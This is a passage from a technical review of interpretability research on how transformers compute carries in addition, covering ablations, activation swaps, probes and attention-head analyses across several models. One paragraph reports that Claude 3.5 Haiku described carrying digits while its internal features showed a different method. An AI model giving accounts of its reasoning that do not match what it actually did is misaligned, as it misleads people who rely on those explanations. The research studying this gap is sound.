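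Training may favour this kind of duplication. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a theoretical result that gradient descent on hierarchical data tends to spread predictive power over several components, so the others can compensate when one is lost. It is an open question whether this explains the spare carry nodes in adders.

Quirke and colleagues also tested whether the nodes on their map were enough for addition. In the five-digit adder, they kept 48 of the 152 nodes and destroyed the contribution of the rest. Accuracy was still 0.94, whereas a random set of 48 nodes got no sums right, so the map contains a working adder. The result is weaker evidence about long chains, because a method that looks ahead only two columns would get more than 98 per cent of random five-digit sums right. The errors on the other 6 per cent of sums also mean that some of the discarded nodes were useful.

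The same test on mixed models exposed a bigger gap, this time in subtraction. Borrows can chain like carries, because a column passes a borrow along when its two digits are equal. With only the mapped nodes left, a six-digit mixed model still selected the right operation but got some digits wrong in subtraction. The missing nodes were attention heads in the last layer that delivered the borrow. Ablation had missed them because each was redundant on its own. Restoring about ten of them brought subtraction back to at least 0.94, while restoring random nodes barely helped until about 80 had been added.

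Swapping these heads as a group flipped the digit every time, while swapping any one of them had almost no effect. The matched control never flipped the digit. This is the study's clearest case of a mechanism that testing heads one at a time would have missed. However, Quirke and colleagues ran these experiments on only one training run per model.

### One method, different wiring

The accurate models use the same method, but the head that performs a given subtask can differ from model to model, and two heads at the same position can split a subtask. Some models also compute the old yes-or-no Make Carry, which ST makes unnecessary. Quirke and colleagues plotted the outputs of the heads that compute ST and found that the shape of the plot varied from head to head, but the sums always fell into the same three groups.

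Probes found the resolved carry with a lag of two tokens in models that add five- and six-digit numbers, and three tokens in models that add eight-digit numbers. In models for 10 to 13 digits, sums with and without a carry lie closer together in the activations, which makes it hard to trace where the carry comes from. Quirke and colleagues think the network may be storing the columns as a place-value code, in which each column's contribution shrinks with its place. On this view, longer sums have to fit more digits into the same range. They don't regard this as a change of method. The longer adders still have the combiner's step and the redundancy, but probing alone can't establish how the network represents the carry before that step.

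Mixed models reuse much of the addition machinery for borrows. In one that started from a trained adder's weights, 88 per cent of the copied nodes took part in addition after the new training, and 83 per cent in subtractions with a positive answer. Nodes that had classified columns for carries learned to classify them for borrows as well, and both operations used the same combiners in the last layer. Models that learned both operations from scratch also shared nodes. However, a six-digit mixed model represented carries and borrows along nearly perpendicular directions in activation space (a cosine of about 0.21, where 1 means identical). The borrow direction was nearly the same for subtractions with positive and negative answers (about 0.9). Three heads deliver the borrow signal in the six-digit mixed model, while a single head delivers most of it in the eight-digit one.

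In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) found that even a single network can handle carries differently in different columns. They trained six-layer transformers to multiply four-digit numbers, again with extra examples that had many carries. In long multiplication a column adds up several products, so the carries went as high as 30. They put a space before each answer digit, which gave the model a position for preparing that digit. With the spaces, the best model got 89 per cent of the products exactly right, and without them a single run reached 1 per cent.

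Satariyan and colleagues took a sum with a carry of 10 and replaced the activation at the space before the thousands digit with one from a sum with a carry of 5. The digit changed to match the new carry in 46 per cent of cases when they made the swap after the third layer, and in 84 per cent after the fifth. For the column to its left, the same kind of swap had no effect until after the fifth layer. That column's carry first had an effect one space earlier, where the model was producing the next digit to the left, which depends on the same carry. A researcher who tested only the column's own space could have concluded that the network didn't use the carry there.

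They acknowledge one weakness in their swaps. Because they paired addition problems with the same or nearly the same column sum, a successful swap might have moved either the carry alone or the column's total with the carry already included. Sources with different column sums would distinguish the two possibilities.

These models are specialized, and their training data required them to handle long carry chains. Quirke and colleagues, whose adders have about 10 million parameters, do not claim that large language models add in the same way, and they cite evidence that the most advanced ones combine several different kinds of circuit.

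## Separate digit circuits in pretrained models

Language models learn to add mostly from ordinary text, without a training set built around carries. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) searched four such models for neurons that control a single digit of the answer. They found groups of MLP neurons that often change the units, tens or hundreds digit without changing the other two. But when they swapped in a column that should produce a carry, the next digit usually did not change.

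### Picking out the neurons

The models were Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, OLMo 2 7B and Gemma 2 9B, all without the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. The Llama and OLMo models encode a three-digit number as one token, while Gemma uses one token per digit. Each prompt contained a solved example followed by the problem, such as "157 + 431 = 588; 347 + 231 =".

To find the neurons for a column, Baeumel and colleagues recorded activations on 1,000 sums without carries and sorted the sums by the pair of digits in that column. For the units, 347 + 231 and 217 + 651 belong to the same class because both add 7 and 1. They then gave each neuron a Fisher score, which compares how much its activation differs between classes with how much it varies within them:

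F = Σ n_p (μ_p − μ)² / Σ n_p σ_p²

Here p runs over the digit pairs and n_p is the number of sums with that pair. The neuron's activation has mean μ_p and variance σ_p² on those sums, and mean μ over all sums. Suppose a neuron averages 1 on half of the digit pairs and 3 on the other half, with equal numbers of sums in each half and a variance of 1 within each pair. Its score F is 1, and the digit pair accounts for half of its total variance. In general, the digit pair accounts for a share F / (1 + F) of the variance. Baeumel and colleagues tried seven cut-offs between 0.4 and 1.0, and each column's group consisted of the neurons that scored above the cut-off.

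A high score means that a neuron's activation depends on the digits in a column, but the neuron doesn't necessarily add them. In Llama 3 8B, one neuron in the units group responds when the second operand ends in 2, another when the answer ends in 6, and another when the answer is even. The hundreds group includes a neuron that responds to answers from 900 to 999. Other researchers describe such neurons as a "bag of heuristics", and Baeumel and colleagues suggest that these neurons may be pieces of the digit circuits.

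Because the sums used have no carries, the column sum t_i always equals the result digit s_i, and the score can't distinguish a neuron that responds to t_i from one that responds to s_i. A neuron that fires only when a column sums to 10 or more would never have fired on these sums, so it would have missed the cut-off.

To choose which layers to search, Baeumel and colleagues swapped the whole output of one attention block or MLP at a time, at the last token of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, attention brought the second operand to that position at layer 15 and the first operand at layer 16. The search started there, because earlier MLPs can't add digits that haven't arrived, and ended at layer 24. Extending it to layer 28 made little difference. The operands arrived at layer 17 in OLMo, 28 in Gemma and 39 in the larger Llama.

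### Changing one digit

Baeumel and colleagues illustrate the swap with 347 + 231 = 578 as the base and 261 + 512 = 773 as the source. When they replace the activations of the units group in the base with those from the source, the answer becomes 573, which has the source's units digit and the base's hundreds and tens digits.

In the main experiments, the two sums shared one operand, as in 123 + 456 = 579 and 123 + 562 = 685, and neither had a carry. The other operand differed in every digit, so each way of mixing the two answers gave a different number. The table shows how often the model's output flipped from the base's answer to the predicted mixture across 200 pairs that differed in the second operand.

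| Model | Units group | Tens group | Hundreds group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

When the first operand differed instead, the rates for Llama 3 8B were 42.5, 38.5 and 58.5 per cent. These rates are good evidence that the groups affect the digits, because neurons unconnected with a digit would almost never produce the one predicted number. However, they were measured at the best cut-off for each group, so they may somewhat overstate the effect.

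The swaps worked less reliably than the 573 example suggests. In Llama 3 8B, swapping the units group lowered the average probability of the base's answer by 79 percentage points but raised the predicted answer's by only 31. Another 11 points went to the answer that took both its tens and units digits from the source. About 30 points went to numbers that no mixture of the two answers can produce, so the swap often damaged the addition instead of changing one digit. In the larger Llama, the base's answer lost only 37 points, and the model more often kept its original answer.

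The damage may be partly due to the size of the groups, which include 60.3 per cent of the MLP neurons in the layers searched in Llama 3 8B. The groups overlap by less than 2 per cent at cut-offs of 0.7 and above. Baeumel and colleagues take this as a sign of modularity, but the score makes large overlaps difficult. At a cut-off of 0.7, a column's digits account for at least 41 per cent of the variance of each neuron in its group. If the columns vary independently, no neuron can belong to all three groups, and a neuron in two groups has little variance left for anything else. The swaps are better evidence that the groups have different functions.

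A far smaller set of neurons may be enough for addition. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) ranked the same model's neurons by their effect on the answer. From layer 16 on, they kept only the top neurons that symbolic sums, word problems and Python code had in common, and replaced the rest with their averages. With 100 to 500 of the 14,336 neurons kept per layer, the model's score for the correct answer was almost as high as before. They left the attention heads and earlier layers intact and didn't separate the neurons by digit, but the contrast with 60 per cent suggests that many neurons in the digit groups contain information about digits that the answer hardly depends on. Like a probe, the Fisher score can detect such information whether or not the model uses it.

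The neuron groups for each digit position in subtraction were mostly different from those in addition. Among the 100 highest-scoring neurons in each layer, the two operations shared on average 19 per cent for the units, 9 per cent for the tens and 20 per cent for the hundreds. The small mixed models of Quirke and colleagues reused most of their addition nodes for subtraction, but each node was a whole attention head or MLP. Two operations can share an MLP while using different neurons in it.

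### Swapping in a carry

Baeumel and colleagues then tested Llama 3 8B on two swaps, using 200 pairs for each. In every pair, the source had a carry and the base did not.

| Group swapped | Base | Source | If only the digit changes | If the carry comes too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 347 + 231 = 578 | 347 + 415 = 762 | 572 | 582 |
| Tens | 347 + 231 = 578 | 347 + 482 = 829 | 528 | 628 |

In the source for the first swap, the units sum to 12. The swap most increased the probability of the answer with only the units digit changed, which in this example goes from 8 to 2 and gives 572. The answer with a carry, 582, gained much less. If the units group also supplied the carry, the swap should have changed the tens digit from 7 to 8 as well. Swapping the tens group had the same result one column to the left.

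This resembles the one-layer model of Quirke and Barez, where one head supplies the last digit of the column sum and other heads check for carries. Swapping only the output of the head that supplies the digit would also turn 578 into 572 in that model.

Baeumel and colleagues infer that the digit groups work largely independently and that separate mechanisms probably handle the carry. They may be right, but how they chose neurons favoured this result. Any neurons that detect a column sum of 10 or more would have been inactive on the sums used to choose the groups, so the swap would not have changed them, and they would still have indicated that 7 + 1 makes no carry. Such neurons could be in the same layers as the units group and interact closely with it.

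The tens digit could also have received its original incoming carry by a route that the swap didn't touch. Attention has already copied both operands to the last position, and swapping the outputs of some MLP neurons doesn't erase those copies, so the tens neurons could still use the base's 7 and 1 to determine that no carry is due. Alternatively, the model could work out the carry at the second operand, and an attention head could bring it to the answer. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Peixu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports heads that control carries. In either case, the incoming carry stays at 0 and the answer is 572. So the result is good evidence that the swapped units neurons don't determine the carry by themselves, but it doesn't show that the model has a separate carry mechanism.

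Reversing the first swap would help test whether the base's carry survives when the units digit is replaced. With 762 as the base and 578 as the source, the units digit should change from 2 to 8. An answer of 768 would mean that the carry survived, while 758 would mean that it disappeared along with the old units digit. The published version can't distinguish these cases because its base has no carry, so a surviving "no carry" signal looks the same as no signal.

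Swapping the tens group between the same two sums would test whether that group already includes the carry. In 347 + 415, the tens digits add up to 5, and the carry makes the result 6. Putting the tens group from this sum into 347 + 231 should give 568 if the group includes the carry and 558 if it holds only the column sum. Baeumel and colleagues report neither test.

Dalton (2026) is more sceptical in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*. Dalton argues that since the carry is essential to addition, circuits that leave it unchanged may be only an incidental part of how a model adds. Dalton's own attempts to control the carry in another model, Olmo 3, mostly failed too.

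When Gemma is about to write the hundreds digit, the hundreds group takes up 70 to 90 per cent of the MLP neurons in each layer from 28 on. The tens group is large only in layers 28 to 31, and there is no units group. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the tens group may determine whether the hundreds receive a carry, which would fit their proposal that models look only one column ahead. However, the only group they report swapping in Gemma is the hundreds group. The absence of a units group is also weak evidence, because the units can affect the hundreds digit only when the tens sum to 9. A neuron that responded to the units only in those cases would have a low Fisher score.

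### When the carry becomes readable

In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) tried to find the layers at which the carry and other quantities appear. Yan gave Llama 3 8B Instruct, the chatbot version of the model used in the carry test, prompts of the form "Calculate: 347 + 231 = ". Yan trained a separate linear probe at each of the 32 layers, on the last position of the prompt, and also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier layer to see which token scores highest there.

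| What Yan looked for | When it appeared |
|---|---|
| A carry out of the units, tens or hundreds | Accuracy rose from about layer 14 and was near 100% by layer 19 |
| The total, among neighbouring numbers such as 500 to 509 | Accuracy rose sharply around layer 16 and was near 100% from layer 19 |
| Each digit of the answer | Accuracy was high and stable after about layer 28 |
| The correct answer as the favoured token | First happened between layers 23 and 31 |

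Yan concludes that the model first recognises the form of the problem, then computes carries and the total, then represents the separate digits, and finally prepares the output. It is doubtful that the digits appear so late. The numbers from 500 to 509 differ only in their units digit, so a probe that distinguishes them at layer 19 is reading the units digit there. Yan's digit probes were trained on only 1,000 problems, compared with 400 for each total in the other experiment, which may be why they succeeded only at later layers.

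Probes trained by Naganna and colleagues also point to an earlier layer. The probes predicted the exact answer from about 990 possibilities, for a mixture of four arithmetic operations, so a correct prediction required every digit to be right, including those that depend on a carry. Accuracy first passed 50 per cent at layer 19 and peaked at 92 per cent at layer 29.

On Yan's evidence, a carry would appear at the last position somewhere between layers 14 and 19, mostly within the layers that Baeumel and colleagues searched. But this timing could simply reflect when the operands reach that position, which is at layers 15 and 16. A linear probe may be able to compute a carry from the operands' digits even if the model hasn't. Yan acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and doesn't show that the model uses the information the probes detect. These probes also couldn't have detected a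 carry that the model computed at the second operand until attention copied it to the last position.

Yan didn't probe the column sums, so the results can't show whether the model computes t_i and then adds c_i, as the column algorithm does, or reaches the digit in some other way.

### A rough total and an exact units digit

A model can also get the tens digit right without a separate carry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLPs using 30 million features, which are easier to interpret than neurons because each tends to respond to one recognisable thing. They then traced how the features active on this sum influence one another and the answer.

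"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes two main paths that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. In the approximate path, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92. The other path is exact but handles only the units digit, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Together they favour 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

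In the column algorithm, the tens sum to 8 and a carry from the units raises this to 9. The approximate path in Claude's circuit responds to the size of the whole numbers, so it includes the effect of the carry without representing it separately. If the estimate is less than 5 from the true sum, the closest number with the correct units digit is the right answer. An estimate of 92 is close enough to give 95, but 89 is closer to 85. For longer numbers, the estimate would still have to be within 5 of the total, or the model would need exact paths for other columns.

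Lindsey and colleagues showed that the exact path affects the output by intervening on the model's features as it processed a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model normally predicts 1995 as the publication year, apparently by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume. When they replaced the feature for adding 6 and 9 with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

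This swap doesn't test how the model handles carries, because 15 and 18 both produce a carry. Replacing the feature with one for adding 1 and 2, which produces no carry, would be more informative. The prediction should then be 1983 if the units path also supplies the carry, and 1993 if an approximate path sets the tens digit.

The same idea suggests another way to analyse the carry test in Llama. If swapping the units group left an estimate near 578 in place, the new units digit of 2 should favour 582, which is closer to 578 than 572 is. A carry would also give 582, although the swap moved no carry. In the published test the tens digit usually stayed the same, which counts against a simple version of this account, but for many pairs of sums the closest number would have the old tens digit anyway. Sorting the pairs by the distance between the old and new units digits would separate the two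 explanations.

Llama contains some of the features found in Claude. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for them among the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. For each units digit, at least one neuron's contribution to the output clearly separated sums ending in that digit from the rest, almost perfectly for some digits. These neurons were in layers 19 to 31. The study also found neurons for the tens digit, including one in layer 28. It labelled the sums by the answer's tens digit, so any carry must already have affected the input to these neurons.

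When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it got 95 for 36 + 59, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the features active when it gave the answer were the same approximate and exact features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from explanations in its training data, and learned to add by a separate process. A model's description of carrying is therefore poor evidence that it carries internally.

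The traced circuit is a simplification. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small part of what the model does. A separate carry signal could be in the part it doesn't capture. The method also takes the attention patterns from the original model as given, so it can't explain how the attention heads select the digits they bring together.

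## Attention heads that bring the carry to the answer

When Baeumel and colleagues swapped a column in Llama 3 8B, the neighbouring digit usually stayed the same, which suggests that the carry reaches the answer by another route. Peixu and colleagues found a likely route in Mistral-7B, Llama2-7B and Gemma-7B. In each model, a few attention heads attend to the column immediately to the right of the digit the model is writing. Removing two of these heads from Gemma-7B cut its accuracy on the simplest carries from 99.3 to 1.5 per cent.

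### Real carries and look-alikes

All three models give each digit its own token, so they write the answer one digit at a time. Peixu and colleagues tested them on matched sums. In a real carry chain of length d, the d − 1 columns to the right of the digit in question each sum to 9, and the next column produces a carry. A look-alike has the same run of 9s, but the column at the end produces no carry. These pairs show the difference for the leading digit:

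| d | Real carry | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 + 37 = 82 | 45 + 32 = 77 |
| 2 | 445 + 357 = 802 | 445 + 352 = 797 |
| 4 | 23333 + 36667 = 60000 | 23333 + 36665 = 59998 |

This length includes the column that produces the carry, so at d = 1 no column sums to 9. It equals the lookahead a model needs to get the leading digit right.

Some mistakes show up only on look-alikes. At d = 4, Gemma-7B got 80.6 per cent of the real carries right but only 37.3 per cent of the look-alikes. A model that always added a carry would get 100 per cent on real carries and 0 per cent on look-alikes, so Gemma's higher score probably comes largely from a tendency to carry whenever there is a run of 9s. Its average over the two sets is 59 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent it would get by always carrying or never carrying.

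### Swapping what a head copies

The output of an attention head at position p is a weighted sum:

output_p = W Σ_j a_(p,j) v_j

The weight a_(p,j) sets how much the head takes from position j, and the weights add up to 1. The head takes its content from the value vector v_j, which it computes from the residual stream at position j. The matrix W converts the weighted sum of these vectors into a form that the head can add to the residual stream.

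Peixu and colleagues ran a model on both sums of a pair and replaced one head's value vectors in the first run with those from the second. The head kept the same attention weights but copied different content. They did this for each head in turn and measured the change in output probability, which they call the total effect.

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, use "total effect" differently, to mean the effect of changing the input. In their study of gender bias, for example, they change "The nurse said that" to "The man said that". Changing one component while keeping the sentence the same gives an indirect effect. In their terms, the swaps by Peixu and colleagues measure indirect effects, so an effect of 0.521 doesn't mean that one head accounts for 52 per cent of a carry's whole effect.

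| Model | d | Largest effect | Heads with the two largest effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 0.521 | Layer 20, head 30; layer 17, head 25 |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 0.023 | Layer 15, head 20; layer 3, head 17 |
| Llama2-7B | 1 | 0.315 | Layer 15, head 15; layer 13, head 23 |
| Llama2-7B | 2 | 0.036 | Layer 14, head 4; layer 14, head 7 |

In Gemma-7B, the important heads are in layers 20 to 23. Peixu and colleagues also added digits before and after the original numbers in Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B, for example turning 445 + 357 into 2144552 + 3235715. The same heads ranked highest, and in Mistral-7B the largest effect at d = 1 stayed between 0.506 and 0.542. The result therefore isn't limited to very short sums or to the first digit of an answer.

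We would expect the fall from d = 1 to d = 2 if models look only one column ahead for a carry, but measuring it in probabilities may make it look steeper than it is. A model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Suppose the digit with the carry had a probability of 1 per cent before each swap in Mistral-7B. Raising that probability by 0.521 would take an increase of about 4.7 in the digit's logit, while raising it by 0.023 would take about 1.2. The first effect would be about 23 times as large as the second in probability but only about four times as large in logits.

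Swapping one head at a time can also miss a carry signal that several heads share. At d = 2, different heads have the largest effects, and Peixu and colleagues conclude that each head handles chains of a particular length. The ranking of the heads is weak evidence for this because some effects are as small as 0.023. In Llama2-7B, a few heads kept some of their effect at every length the researchers tested.

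Another experiment by Peixu and colleagues raises doubts about what information the swaps moved. In Mistral-7B, they swapped value vectors between two look-alikes, neither of which has a carry. The results were not significantly different from those of the original swaps, and similar heads stood out. If a head copied only a yes-or-no carry signal, replacing one "no" with another should have had no effect. The value vectors probably contain other information too, such as the digits of the neighbouring column. The swaps show that these heads influence the answer, but the mistakes a model makes without these heads are better evidence that they help with carrying.

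### One column at a time

These heads can help with a carry from the next column because they attend to the two operands' digits in column i − 1 while the model writes the digit in column i. In 347 + 415 = 762, such a head attends to the tens digits, 4 and 1, while the model writes the 7. Those digits sum to 5, so the hundreds receive no carry. While the model writes the 6, the head attends to the ones digits, 7 and 5, which sum to 12, so the tens receive a carry.

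Kruthoff had seen similar staircase-shaped attention patterns in Alpaca, Llemma and Zephyr. Wang, Yu and Ming, three of the four researchers behind the present study, had reported in *Is Transformer a Stochastic Parrot?* (2024) that attention layers use fixed patterns to transfer carries and digits.

A head with a fixed attention pattern attends to the same column whatever the digits are, so it can miss a carry that starts further to the right. In 445 + 357, the head attends to the tens digits while the model writes the first digit of the answer. The tens digits sum to 9, so whether they produce a carry depends on the units digits, which the head doesn't attend to. The model would need another head for the column two places to the right, another for three places, and so on, as well as a way to decide which one to rely on. The one-layer model of Quirke and Barez worked much like this, with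 one head for the neighbouring column and one for the column beyond it.

MLPs help prepare what the heads deliver. When Peixu and colleagues swapped MLP outputs in Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B, the models' output also changed, mostly after swaps in layers before the important heads. When they repeated the swaps while holding the two most important heads at their original activations, the MLPs' effect became insignificant, so the early MLPs influence the carry mainly through these heads. MLPs after the heads may also use the carry. In Gemma 2 9B, Baeumel and colleagues changed the hundreds digit by swapping in MLP neurons for a tens column that produces a carry. Attention heads could still deliver the carry in this case, since MLP neurons can process what the heads bring.

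Activations at the "=" sign changed in the same layers. Peixu and colleagues plotted them with t-SNE, a method that tends to place similar vectors close together on a map. In Llama2-7B, sums with and without a carry were mixed together at layer 12 and separated at layer 13, the first layer where swapping a head had a substantial effect at d = 1. In Mistral-7B, the change came at layer 17, which contains one of its two most important heads. The column sums emerged more gradually. Like a probe, such a map shows only that the information is present, but the timing is consistent with attention heads bringing it to the "=" sign.

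### What a model writes without the heads

Peixu and colleagues also set the output of the two most important heads to zero. In Gemma-7B, accuracy at d = 1 fell from 99.3 to 1.5 per cent. The model now wrote the last digit of the column sum without adding the carry, so 45 + 37 would become 72. This error accounted for 99.4 per cent of Gemma's changed answers, 98.3 per cent of Llama2's and 97.8 per cent of Mistral's. On chains of length 4 and 10, the shares were also at least 97 per cent.

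The models could evidently still add the digits in a column, so the heads are necessary for carrying but not for the rest of the addition. This agrees with the separate digit circuits that Baeumel and colleagues found in other models. In Kruthoff's small encoders, by contrast, removing the decision head caused unwanted carries.

The ablation doesn't show whether the heads deliver a finished carry. If they brought only the neighbouring column's digits and a later MLP used them to detect the carry, removing the heads would cause the same mistake. The ablation also replaces the heads' output with zero, which Heimersheim and Nanda note has no special meaning in a network. In most cases, they recommend swapping in activations from another input instead. Here a later layer might respond to zero as it would to "no carry", which would make the mistakes look more orderly than the mechanism is.

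### Pointing the heads at the right column

If fixed attention causes mistakes on long chains, moving the attention to the right column should prevent some of them. Peixu and colleagues tested this by changing the attention weights as the models worked, without any further training. For each digit of the answer, their program follows these steps:

1. It adds the two digits in the next column to the right.
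2. If they sum to 9, it moves right until it reaches a column that doesn't.
3. If that column sums to 10 or more, it directs attention to the column's digits, using the weights of the two most important heads for a chain of that length.
4. If the column sums to 8 or less, it sets the attention to those digits to zero.

If every remaining column sums to 9, the program also cuts off the attention. The table gives the percentage of random sums that two of the models got right.

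| Digits per number | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, re-weighted | Gemma-7B | Gemma-7B, re-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.21 | 72.45 | 7.73 | 15.45 |
| 20 | 2.98 | 38.21 | 0.08 | 4.32 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 14.12 | 0.01 | 1.14 |
| 40 | 0.00 | 4.63 | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| 60 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The experiment tests whether a model can use the carry when its attention goes to the right place. Mistral often can, and its accuracy on 20-digit sums rises from about 3 to 38 per cent. This isn't a method for making language models add better, because the program has to work out the true carry before it can change the attention, and a program that knows every carry could simply write the answer.

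Even this test gives the model too much help. The program strengthens attention to the deciding column when there is a carry and cuts it off when there isn't. The ablations had already shown that models tend not to carry when these heads are inactive, so the program may be supplying the carry itself, not just directing the model to the column that determines it. A stricter test would direct attention to the deciding column in both cases, using the length of the chain but not the carry. If accuracy rose as much, fixed attention would be a much more convincing explanation of the failures.

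Re-weighting left most of the 20-digit sums wrong. Peixu and colleagues explain that it recovers only part of the information from distant columns, and that it doesn't help a model add the two digits in a column or match up the right digits. It slightly lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy on two-digit numbers, from 95.5 to 94.2 per cent, but raised it from 36.3 to 66.3 per cent on six-digit numbers. The model's ten-digit results are inconsistent, rising from 4.1 to 15.5 per cent in one table and from 0.04 to 3.73 per cent in another, so its figures for long numbers deserve less trust.

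### Training on carry chains

Further training on carry chains produced a different mechanism. Peixu and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a smaller model, on a mixture of 30 per cent real chains, 30 per cent look-alikes and 40 per cent random sums with numbers of up to 80 digits. After training on chains up to length 10, the model solved 99.7 per cent of real chains at d = 4 and 91.7 per cent at d = 10.

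The old heads that attend to the next column still handled chains of length 1 and 2, but two new kinds of head had appeared for longer chains. In 233331 + 366671 = 600002, the first digit depends on a carry from the tens, where 3 + 7 = 10, because the three columns in between each sum to 9. While the model writes the 6, a *target head* attends mostly to that 7. Which digit it attends to depends on the column sums as well as the digit's position, whereas the old heads use only position.

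The target head depends on a *detection head*, which is active before the model reaches the "=" sign. At each digit of the second operand, the detection head brings in information about the matching digit of the first. The position of the 7 can then hold information about the 3 above it as well, which explains how the target head could get a carry from a single position. Peixu and colleagues suggest that the detection head helps determine whether the column produces a carry and passes on information about the length of the chain, but they call this a guess. Kruthoff's addition heads in Alpaca formed a similar relay, in which one moved information from the first number to the second and the other moved it to the output.

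When Peixu and colleagues set the detection head's output to zero, the target head's attention pattern broke down, which supports a connection between the two heads. They found the same kinds of head in layers 7 and 24 of a fine-tuned Llama2-7B. The table shows percentage accuracy on real chains.

| Heads removed | Gemma2-2B, d = 4 | Gemma2-2B, d = 10 | Llama2-7B, d = 4 | Llama2-7B, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
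| None | 99.7 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| Detection head | 55.4 | 54.3 | 45.2 | 42.2 |
| Target head | 51.6 | 54.2 | 42.6 | 43.3 |
| Both | 44.1 | 48.1 | 41.5 | 40.1 |
| Random | 99.1 | 90.5 | 99.1 | 95.2 |

At d = 1 and d = 2, removing either head had no effect, and removing both still left accuracy above 99 per cent. On longer chains, removing both was only slightly worse than removing one, as expected if the heads work in sequence, because breaking either link would stop the signal. Accuracy of about 50 per cent might mean that the model was guessing whether to carry, but the table has no results for look-alikes, which would show whether the model could still tell them from real carries.

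The target head selects the deciding digit by itself, which Quirke and colleagues could not establish for any single head in their small adders. A head that finds the nearest column not summing to 9 could in principle work at any distance, but Gemma2-2B's accuracy fell sharply once chains were longer than any in training. The model also made errors on look-alikes longer than those in training, which it would have answered correctly if it had simply stopped carrying.

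Number length alone is an unlikely cause, because the random training sums contained far longer numbers. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* similarly found that small transformers could handle longer numbers but not longer chains. Peixu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model failing to form the necessary heads, because no head had a substantial effect in the swaps at length 12. But whatever caused the collapse, swapping the carry won't change an answer that no longer depends on the true carry, so the missing effect may be another symptom of the collapse.

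### When the columns slip

Carry errors are only some of the mistakes models make in long sums. Peixu and colleagues sorted Mistral-7B's mistakes on random sums of 5, 10, 15 and 20 digits into four types: missed carries, extra carries, wrong column sums and misaligned columns. In a misaligned sum, the model adds digits from different columns, such as the hundreds digit of one number and the tens digit of the other. Missed carries were the most common mistake in short sums, but as the numbers grew longer, misalignment came to account for the vast majority of mistakes. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) also found misalignment in frontier models.

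Peixu and colleagues cite earlier work that attributes misalignment largely to positional encodings, the signals that give a transformer each token's position. Their re-weighting was meant to correct only missed and extra carries, yet on 20-digit sums it cut Mistral's share of wrong answers from 97 to 62 per cent, a reduction of more than a third. If misalignment caused the vast majority of those errors, correcting carries alone should have achieved less. The program may also have helped with alignment, because it located each column from the digits themselves and directed the model's attention there. In that case, the rise in accuracy to 38 per cent overstates how much of Mistral's difficulty with long sums comes from carries.

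## Searching for a carry subspace in pretrained models

When Peixu and colleagues swapped what an attention head copies, they probably moved digits as well as carries. Swapping a whole component often moves more than one quantity, because a network can store several in the same neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) is more selective because it learns which directions in activation space to swap. Researchers have used DAS to look for a carry in Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3, but they haven't found directions that reliably control the carry.

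### Swapping directions instead of neurons

Geiger and colleagues, who introduced DAS in 2023, explain the idea with a tiny network. It takes two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

h_1 = x_1 cos 20° − x_2 sin 20°

h_2 = x_1 sin 20° + x_2 cos 20°

The output is "true" if h_1 + h_2 is more than 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1) the neurons hold −0.34 and 0.94, and for (1, 1) they hold 0.60 and 1.28. If the first neuron represented the first input, replacing its value in the run on (0, 1) with its value from (1, 1) should make the output "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the output stays "false", and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent its first input.

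Rotating the two neurons back by 20 degrees solves the problem, because the rotated coordinates are the two inputs. If the researcher swaps the first coordinate and then undoes the rotation, the neurons hold 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the output is "true", as predicted.

In a language model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns it. For one layer and one token position, it works as follows:

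1. Run the network on a base and a source, and record the activations h_base and h_source, each a list of d numbers.
2. Rotate both with the same d × d matrix, R.
3. Replace m of the base's rotated coordinates with the source's.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run on the base.

As a formula, the new activation is

h_new = Rᵀ[(1 − M) ∘ (R h_base) + M ∘ (R h_source)]

Here M is a list of d numbers, 1 for each coordinate to swap and 0 for the others. ∘ means multiplying entry by entry, and Rᵀ undoes the rotation. The activation keeps its base value in every direction outside the m chosen ones.

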